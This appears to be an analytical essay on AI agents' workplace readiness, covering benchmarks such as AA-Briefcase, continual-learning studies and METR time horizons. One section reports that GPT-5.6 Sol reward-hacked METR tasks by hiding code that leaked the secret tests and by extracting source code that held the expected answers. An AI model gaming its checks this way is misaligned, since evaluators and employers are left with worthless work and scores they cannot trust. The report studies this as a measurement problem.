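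Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the sources contradict one another. A task can require an agent to draw on hundreds of files, and the instructions leave out some requirements that appear only in a message or a meeting transcript.

Graders check each product against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the agent used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. They also compare the quality of its analysis and presentation with that of another model's product. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which the difference between two ratings indicates how often one player should beat the other.

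In June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), Fable 5 passed 56% of all checks, compared with 51% for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A manager would find such work useful but would need to go through nearly all of it again.

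The errors change as models improve. Weaker models often overlook relevant files, produce something unusable or hand in nothing. Stronger models usually deliver a finished product but miss some requirements, both stated and hidden. Faulty or unfinished analysis is common at every level.

Difficulty gathering information explains only part of this. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that depended on the instructions alone, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Better search or a longer context window would not fix the failures on the first group, which needed no files.

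Models have improved considerably since June. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 took the lead in July, mainly through more correct answers and better analysis rather than better-looking documents. Each task took about 36 minutes and cost $17.79. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a rating of 1811, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Fable 5.2 with 1781, while Opus 5 has 1653. Under the usual Elo formula, Sonnet 5.5 should beat Opus 5 in about 71% of comparisons. That is fast progress for two months, but the ratings only compare models with one another and don't measure how many of the products are ready for an employer to use.

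Many employees also work from more than text files. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind test with 200 tasks based on architectural drawings, engineering schematics, medical scans and similar material. Fable 5.2 led in November, meeting 57% of the harder criteria by weight, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 54%.

AA-Briefcase gives agents files and assignments like those in a job, but they do each of its 91 tasks in a separate run and don't keep their own earlier work, even when the tasks belong to the same project. An agent that writes the report for week six has never seen the one it wrote for week five. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent does each task as a newcomer.

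### Notes and summaries

Most agents rely on written notes to carry information from one day to the next. The agent or a person records what seems worth keeping, and the scaffold loads the notes at the start of later sessions. Notes are short and easy for an employer to read and correct, but they leave out most of the experience behind them, including details that nobody expected to matter.

Good notes can help an agent a great deal. Next.js, a framework for building websites, publishes tests of coding agents with and without an AGENTS.md file that gives them the framework's documentation. In results from April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 36% of the tests without the file and 64% with it. Both figures are higher than a single attempt would be expected to give, because a test counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. Also, people who know the framework wrote the documentation,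 while an agent that has just started a job has to decide for itself what to write down.

When a long session fills the context window, the scaffold can replace the earlier part with a summary so that the agent can keep working. This is called compaction. Writing the summary requires guessing what the agent will need later. If the agent read in the morning that a supplier's prices exclude tax, and the summary omits this, the afternoon's calculations may be wrong.

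*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on sequences of related problems in six fields. Each sequence has hidden regularities that an agent can discover only by doing the work. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The table names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it benefits from remembering what it has found. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

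A strong model could score well on such problems without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on each problem, and calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (maximum score − average score without)

If an agent averages 40 points out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%.

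| Method | What the agent keeps | Gain with GPT-5.4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The whole record, as long as it fits in the window | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Notepad | Notes that the model updates at each turn | 7.8% | 18.2% |
| Retrieval (Mem0) | Extracted memories, of which it gets the ten most relevant | 20.2% | |
| Playbook (ACE) | Lessons that it updates after each problem | 8.6% | |
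| Compaction (Codex, Claude Code) | One long conversation, summarised as it grows | 14.6% | 23.9% |

Keeping the full history worked at least as well as nearly every more elaborate method. With GPT-5.4, retrieval matched it, while the notepad and the playbook achieved less than half as much. The playbook was also the most expensive method, at $62.80 per run compared with $18.40 for the full history.

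This result favours Aschenbrenner's guess about long context, but the sequences contained only tens of problems, so most of the record could stay in the context window. An employee deals with thousands of problems in a year, and at that scale the agent would have to search the record, summarise it or discard parts of it.

The best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. In the database task, agents often kept an early mistake about how the data was organised, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In a task based on medical studies, coincidental patterns appear to have misled them. The notepad helped Sonnet 4.6 carry knowledge over when conditions changed, but made it slower to adapt to what was new. GPT-5.4 with its full history had the opposite problem, and nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Office work requires both abilities,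 because some rules change every few months and others stay the same for years.

The models in this comparison are from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes the model itself.

### Is continual learning the main obstacle?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, that agents need such a method more than anything else. Patel had spent many hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast, with tasks such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. The models were passable at these from the start, but they did not improve. A human editor also makes mistakes at first, but learns what the audience likes and notices small ways to save time. Patel thought this ability to learn, more than raw intelligence, made people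 useful at work.

A user can rewrite the model's instructions after each mistake, but Patel considered this a poor substitute for learning on the job. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending the student away and writing instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student will play well just from reading the instructions, however good they become. Many jobs also require skills that are hard to put into words.

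Patel granted that models pick up a user's preferences during a long session, but this understanding disappears when the session ends. He doubted that a written summary could preserve it outside fields such as programming, where much of the relevant information is already text. He also thought reinforcement learning would take too much work, since it would require a custom training programme for every small task a human editor learns.

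Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, suggested that bigger models with long enough context windows might get the benefits of continual learning without any change to the model during the job. A model that could keep months of work in its context would not need to learn lasting skills from it. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning there, predicted that continual learning would probably be solved satisfactorily in 2026. He also argued that existing training methods had so far worked on every kind of task that received enough effort.

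If Douglas is right about training, an AI company could teach a model the common parts of accounting or customer support in advance, and an employer would only have to supply the local details. That would shrink the problem considerably but not remove it. The METR contractors were already trained programmers and still took at least five times as long as the maintainers.

Amodei's answer depends on context windows becoming much longer and on models making better use of what is in them. Windows have not become much longer with Opus 5.5, and the second condition is only partly true of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested. Patel has since shortened his timeline, but his description of what happens at the end of a session still fits agents that depend on notes.

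### Training on the job

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), named for the benchmark it introduces, gives a formula that covers both saved notes and changes to the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes θ for the model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training, s for whatever the scaffold has saved, and e for new experience. A learning step U then turns the old weights and saved material into new ones:

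(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Notes change only s. Training on the job would change the weights, θ, so the agent could act on what it had learned without looking it up or using space in the context window. But an employer could not correct a wrong belief in the weights as easily as a line in a file.

Changing a model's weights can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in neural networks as early as 1989. The same weights serve many purposes, so training on a new task can damage an older skill. A model trained for a month on one company's invoices might become worse at writing letters. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old examples, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones.

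Engram used additional weights of this kind in its November 2026 experiments. It gave small open models a fixed set of notes on three workspaces: the law firm, a fictional office-supplies business and Engram's internal documents. It then used reinforcement learning to train the models to answer questions about each workspace, rewarding accuracy and penalising cost. On new questions, the trained models were 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same models with the same notes but no training. They also did better than leading models that had the notes.

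Training cost between 5% and 30% as much as preparing good notes. A trained model still outperformed an untrained one after edits to the workspace totalling 23 million tokens. This suggests that the models had learned how to use notes, such as when to check the original document, rather than memorising the notes' contents.

These are a company's results on its own product area, but they make employer-specific training look affordable. They don't yet show the kind of learning Patel described. Engram trained its models in advance on questions with graded answers, and few employers have such questions for each job. A separate agent wrote the notes, and the model did not improve by noticing its own mistakes during a day's work.

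The exam itself, published in October 2026, is closer to a short career. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, covering 89 professional roles, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, a chip team uses an old processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and documents the faults for customers.

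Agents could keep notes and reusable procedures throughout, but their weights did not change. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2%. These scores include a second attempt, made after the agent was told which category of requirement it had failed. The second attempt raised the median system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

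The scoring makes agents look somewhat worse at a single assignment than they are, because after one failure they get no credit for later assignments in the sequence. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment would pass about 47% of assignments overall and complete 25% of the sequences, close to Opus 5's results. The completion rate also depends on general ability as well as learning, so it is weaker evidence about learning than the paired runs by Asawa and colleagues.

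*Continual Learning Exam* also ranks learning ability in five tiers. At the first tier, fixed rules determine what an agent keeps and when it uses what it kept. At the second, the agent makes these decisions itself within a familiar kind of work. At the third, it can do so in an unfamiliar field without people designing a new procedure. The paper places products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex at the first tier, with early signs of the second. A drop-in worker would need something like the third, because employers don't have to design a new way of learning for each person they hire.

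## How long a task agents can complete alone

Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker would have to know a company well and also finish projects that would take a person weeks. In 2024, leading models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a person a few minutes. By November 2026, they succeeded about as often on tasks that took about a working week. But the estimates for such long tasks are rough, and progress is much clearer in work that a program can check than in work that calls for judgment.

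### From timed people to a success curve

METR times people on its tasks, so it doesn't have to guess how many tokens equal an hour of work. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools the agents get. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, reanalysed the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

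METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. A single slow attempt affects this mean less than it would affect an ordinary average. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

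METR then runs an agent on each task six times. Each run starts afresh with a limit on time and tokens, and a program marks the result as a success or a failure. With the 228 tasks METR had in early 2026, that makes 1,368 runs per model. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have exploited the scoring, and several people review these before METR calculates the results. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

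METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If p is the probability that an agent succeeds on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve has the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and log₂ t = α ÷ β. The 50% time horizon is therefore

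h₅₀ = 2^(α ÷ β)

If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have odds of 1 to 2 on a four-hour task, a success rate of 33%. On an eight-hour task, its odds would be 1 to 4, a success rate of 20%. METR uses the same curve to find horizons for stricter success rates, such as 80%.

The calculation also adjusts for similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families of related tasks among the 228. METR gives each task less weight the larger its family is, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. Without this weighting, an agent could gain a long horizon from being good at one kind of puzzle.

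### How to read a horizon

A 12-hour horizon means that an agent can complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that the agent itself works for 12 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. Agents can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Measuring tasks in human time suits a comparison with Aschenbrenner's forecast, which is about work that would take a person weeks.

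Many small jobs do not add up to a long task. METR gives the example of 1,000 separate maths problems that each take an hour. It would treat them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because an employer could give them to 1,000 people at once. A typical long task is more like finding faults in a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. By this standard, much routine office work consists of short tasks, even if it fills an employee's week.

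The 50% figure is an average across tasks, not an agent's chance of success on each one. METR first estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the models. If task length alone determined an agent's chances, and each run were independent, all the runs by one model on one task would agree about 60% of the time. They agreed 83% of the time. Rerunning a failed task therefore helps an employer less than one might hope. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis of METR's runs, concludes that researchers can use repeated runs, but not horizon curves, to identify how the risk of failure changes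 during a task.

### From minutes to half a day and beyond

The table gives METR's estimates and 95% confidence intervals for some of the leading models of their time, using the larger set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026. The intervals show how much each estimate could change with a different sample of tasks and runs.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
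| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

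When METR first published the series in March 2025, the horizon of the best model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found that an exponential trend fitted that period much better than a straight line or a curve that rises towards infinity at a particular date. It also saw no sign of the growth levelling off.

The pace since then depends partly on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours and 17 minutes to the 3.6 hours in the table, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

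METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the larger set better overall, and the new doubling times are within the range of uncertainty around the old ones. Still, the difference between doubling every 89 days and every 109 days becomes large over two years, so any forecast that extends the trend to a date depends partly on the choice of tasks.

The scaffold had a smaller effect. METR also moved its tests to software from the UK AI Security Institute and ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 122 minutes in the old system and 164 minutes in the new one, but that difference could be due to chance. Only three tasks had clearly different results, about as many as expected from noise.

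### Why METR ran out of tasks

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has an interval of about five hours to almost three days of continuous work, so it shows little more than that the horizon had passed a few hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally. The best models could do almost all the tasks in the tests.

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If the agent passes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of results, and one more success or failure on a very long task can move it by hours.

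Very long tasks were also the weakest part of the collection. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, but it had timed people on only five, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, since four attempts at a 30-hour task would take 120 hours of professional work and some of them would fail. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, described the enlarged set as nearly saturated a few weeks after its introduction.

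In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Mythos Preview's horizon is therefore best treated as at least 16 hours, with no reliable upper limit. As of August, the page listed no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both strong models from that spring, possibly because of METR's limited capacity.

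### How cheating upset the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also became a serious difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested for OpenAI in June 2026. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard scaffold. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting how the work is checked instead of doing it. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

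The horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours. Excluding them also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted the attempts as successes, the horizon was over 270 hours.

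An employer would have good reason to prefer the lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure. A program that passes its tests because it contains the answers is worthless to a client. But this figure may understate what the model could do, since an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the problem properly if the shortcut had not been available.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. That seems reasonable, since the strict estimate is close to its estimate for Opus 4.6 four months earlier.

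METR also notes that the wording of a task and the instructions in the scaffold can change how often a model cheats. A horizon estimate therefore depends partly on how well the testers have closed the loopholes. This matters most for long tasks, because there are few of them and each has a large effect on the estimate. Most workplaces have similar loopholes, in the form of targets that an employee can meet without doing the job.

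### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review.

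The longer tasks let METR measure the leading models again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the news site The Information for the measurement of Astra.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It falls between the 131 days METR had found for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. Progress has therefore stayed fast, but the new figure is no evidence that it is faster than in 2024 and 2025.

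The result also agrees with the earlier series more closely than the wide intervals suggested it would. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. Seven months of growth at the new rate would bring that to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is close to a 40-hour working week. The agreement is partly luck, because the true figure for Opus 4.6 could have been half the estimate or several times it.

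A week is a large part of what Aschenbrenner forecast, a third of a three-week project. At the end of 2024, the best models' horizons were far shorter than a full working day. However, a horizon is the length of task that an agent gets right only half the time, and the tasks come with complete instructions. The lengths of most long tasks in the old set were also estimates, and METR has probably not timed people on many of the new ones.

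Measuring agents' time horizons will take more human work as agents improve. At the current pace of improvement, a set of tests would need tasks eight times as long as the models' present horizon to stay useful for about 11 months. If that horizon is a working week, each task would take a person about two months, and four attempts would take 1,280 hours of professional time. METR could estimate how long the tasks take people instead, but then the human comparison that makes the horizon easy to understand would be based on guesses.

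### How reliable are the human times?

METR treats each task's length as known when it fits the curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, tested how much this matters in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The analysis accounted for the small number of human attempts, for people who tried and failed, and for tasks that nobody completed.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the times of professionals who succeed understate the difficulty of a task that others fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,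 so a 12-hour horizon could really be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

The trend is much firmer than the individual estimates because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor as well, and the ratios stay the same.

An error that differs between short and long tasks would be more serious. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning its strongest people to its hardest tasks, and has asked for the data to check this. If it did, the hard tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average professional, and the horizons of recent models would be too low relative to those of older ones. True growth would then be faster than METR's chart shows.

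### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible function f, which the data could bend as long as it never sloped downwards:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function converts the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for an AI, and it is the same for every model. It was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was not much harder for an AI than one that took a person a few minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

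To check that their version was an improvement, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it to four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every family. Both of their models beat the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy they used, mainly because they made better predictions for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these AIs, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's confidence interval.

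The finding makes some of the early progress less impressive, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were in the flat region, where a small gain in ability could produce a large gain in measured horizon. It matters less for the recent models, whose horizons are all far above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's general ability at the software tasks, without converting it into the time a human would need. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may reflect the models' abilities well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are off.

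Difficulty need not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the longest tasks in their data, which took about 30 hours. If it rises more slowly, agents could go quickly from week-long tasks to month-long ones. If it rises faster, for example because long projects require kinds of planning that short ones never test, the length of task agents can complete could grow more slowly even as the models keep improving at the same rate. The weeks-long projects in Aschenbrenner's forecast fall in this range beyond the data.

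### Work outside software

Nearly all of these tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has also estimated horizons in other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differ greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizon were 40 hours in software but a hundred times shorter in another job, it would succeed only about half the time on 24-minute tasks in that job.

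In some fields, a time horizon may not work at all as a measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply its method to questions about videos, where the time a person needed had little to do with whether an AI succeeded. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found in 2026 that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In the desktop tests, agents also struggled with many tasks that take a person less than half an hour. When length doesn't predict success in a field, saying that agents can do "week-long tasks" there has no clear meaning.

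Aschenbrenner expected agents to do nearly every job that people can do remotely. The METR series is good evidence about programming but much weaker evidence about recruiting, purchasing or account management. This limitation is a bigger problem for his forecast than any of the statistical corrections.

### Work that a program cannot score

Even within software, automatic scoring makes agents look better than they are. Tests can check that new code returns the right values, but they don't show whether other people can read it, whether it fits the rest of the project or whether someone can maintain it next year. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR's *Progress Report* also lists a March 2026 finding that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench would not be accepted into the projects they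 were written for.

The November update deliberately includes tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's researchers judged the designs and found none useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Success on these tasks is judged differently from success in coding. The five tasks METR (2026) used to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release included at least one of each type. The Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible with limited resources, so results can be compared by training time. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation is a collection of arguments with quality ratings. No test program can show that an argument is good, so the only standard is the opinion of people who have thought about it carefully.

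The models are also getting better at designing tests. METR rates Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" at this, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That seems to conflict with the verdict that none of the designs was useful. The most likely explanation is that a design can be nearly good enough as a piece of work and still not be one that a researcher would choose to run.

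Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A few expert opinions on a specialised assignment aren't enough to draw a curve like the one for coding. They also come from a single organisation and a narrow line of work, so they don't show how well agents would do at other tasks, such as writing a marketing plan. But they are consistent with the limits of reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply when success takes months to become clear, as when choosing a research direction.

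Results from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is wide. In November, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimated that, at a success rate of 80%, horizons based on METR's data were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for real work at Google.

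Those ratios are probably less exact than they look. Naam did not have METR measurements for the models in question and estimated their horizons from an index of other test scores. Employees may also ask for things that no agent or person could deliver. But even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, an agent that could handle a full working day of METR's tasks would manage no more than two or three hours of its developers' actual work.

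## How reliably agents work without supervision

An agent with a 50% time horizon of a working week fails on about half of the week-long tasks it attempts. Few employers would let a new hire with that record work alone. If an agent has to succeed 99% of the time, it can handle only tasks that take minutes or even seconds, rather than hours or days. It can still be worth using on much longer tasks if a person checks the results, so its value depends on how much work the checking takes as well as on its success rate.

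### From 50% to 99%

METR initially estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes. tdko, a pseudonymous LessWrong user who follows METR's results, gives 95% intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon.

METR's logistic curve has only two unknowns, so these two horizons are enough to calculate the horizon at any other success rate. If q is the success rate and β is how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer, then

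h_q = h₅₀ ÷ 2^(ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ β)

At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is log₂(137 ÷ 25) ≈ 2.45 halvings below its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, so β, the increase in log-odds per halving, is ln 4 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 0.565. At 99% success, the odds are 99 to 1, which requires ln 99 ÷ 0.565 ≈ 8.1 halvings from the 50% horizon, a factor of about 280. GPT-5's 99% horizon is therefore about 29 seconds.

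Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two. The formula needs only the 50% horizon:

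h_q = h₅₀ × ln q ÷ ln 0.5

At 99%, this gives about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or two minutes for GPT-5.

Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent example. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, and the table uses 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, but this figure is third-hand, taken from a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick.

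| Success rate | GPT-5, METR's curve | GPT-5, constant failure rate | Mythos Preview, METR's curve | Mythos Preview, constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes | 3.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes | 71 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about 40 hours would imply a 99% horizon of 35 minutes if its failure rate is constant, or 9 minutes if its success rate falls as steeply with task length as GPT-5's. Either is long enough to be useful for small clerical jobs, but is a tiny part of a three-week project.

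Progress can continue at high success rates despite the gap between the horizons. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects horizons at stricter levels to grow similarly. In Ord's model, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. He put this delay at about four years when horizons doubled every seven months. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the delay would be less than two years.

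### Why the 99% figures are fragile

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. An agent would have to pass about 300 independent tasks of similar length without a failure before testers could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. METR had only 228 tasks across all lengths. A single faulty task could also make an agent that succeeds 99% of the time look much worse than it is.

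Errors in the 50% and 80% horizons become much larger in the 99% horizon calculated from them. If GPT-5's 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes while its 80% horizon varies across its interval, from 8 to 65 minutes, the 99% horizon ranges from less than a second to 12 minutes.

Corrections to the method have a similar effect. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its calculations, which according to tdko lowered some recent 50% horizons by 10% to 20% and slightly raised the 80% horizons. If a model's 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell by 15% and its 80% horizon rose by 5%, its 99% horizon would rise by about 70%.

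The two models' estimates of Mythos Preview's 99% horizon can move in opposite directions. If its 50% horizon is really 24 hours and its 80% horizon stays the same, the estimate from METR's curve falls from 4 minutes to less than 2, because the wider gap between the two makes the curve flatter. The estimate that assumes a constant failure rate rises from 14 minutes to 21.

Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted new evidence from a more flexible curve, the Weibull. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the failure rate stays constant and less than 1 if it falls during a task. Estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, so agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate implies, but worse on short ones, which matter most for the 99% horizon.

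The Weibull curve fits METR's data almost as well as METR's own curve does, but Ord reports that it gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull but considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, which seems right. The calculations are good evidence that a 99% horizon is far shorter than a 50% horizon, but not that GPT-5's 99% horizon is 29 seconds.

### Does an agent become safer as it goes on?

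The measured failure rate can fall during a task because the agent becomes more reliable as it works, or just because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. In the first case, an employer could supervise the agent less closely once it was well into a project.

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent then succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour tasks would predict only 7% at eight hours. The average success rate declines more slowly, even though the risk of failure per hour stays constant within each task.

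Horizon curves can't be used to tell these explanations apart, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, by Ruiqi Zhao, uses repeated runs of the same task. It finds no good evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the risk may rise. The newer data are less clear, and when Zhao uses only tasks on which METR timed people, none of the ten leading models shows a clear rise. The analysis also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, an assumption that can't be tested with METR's data.

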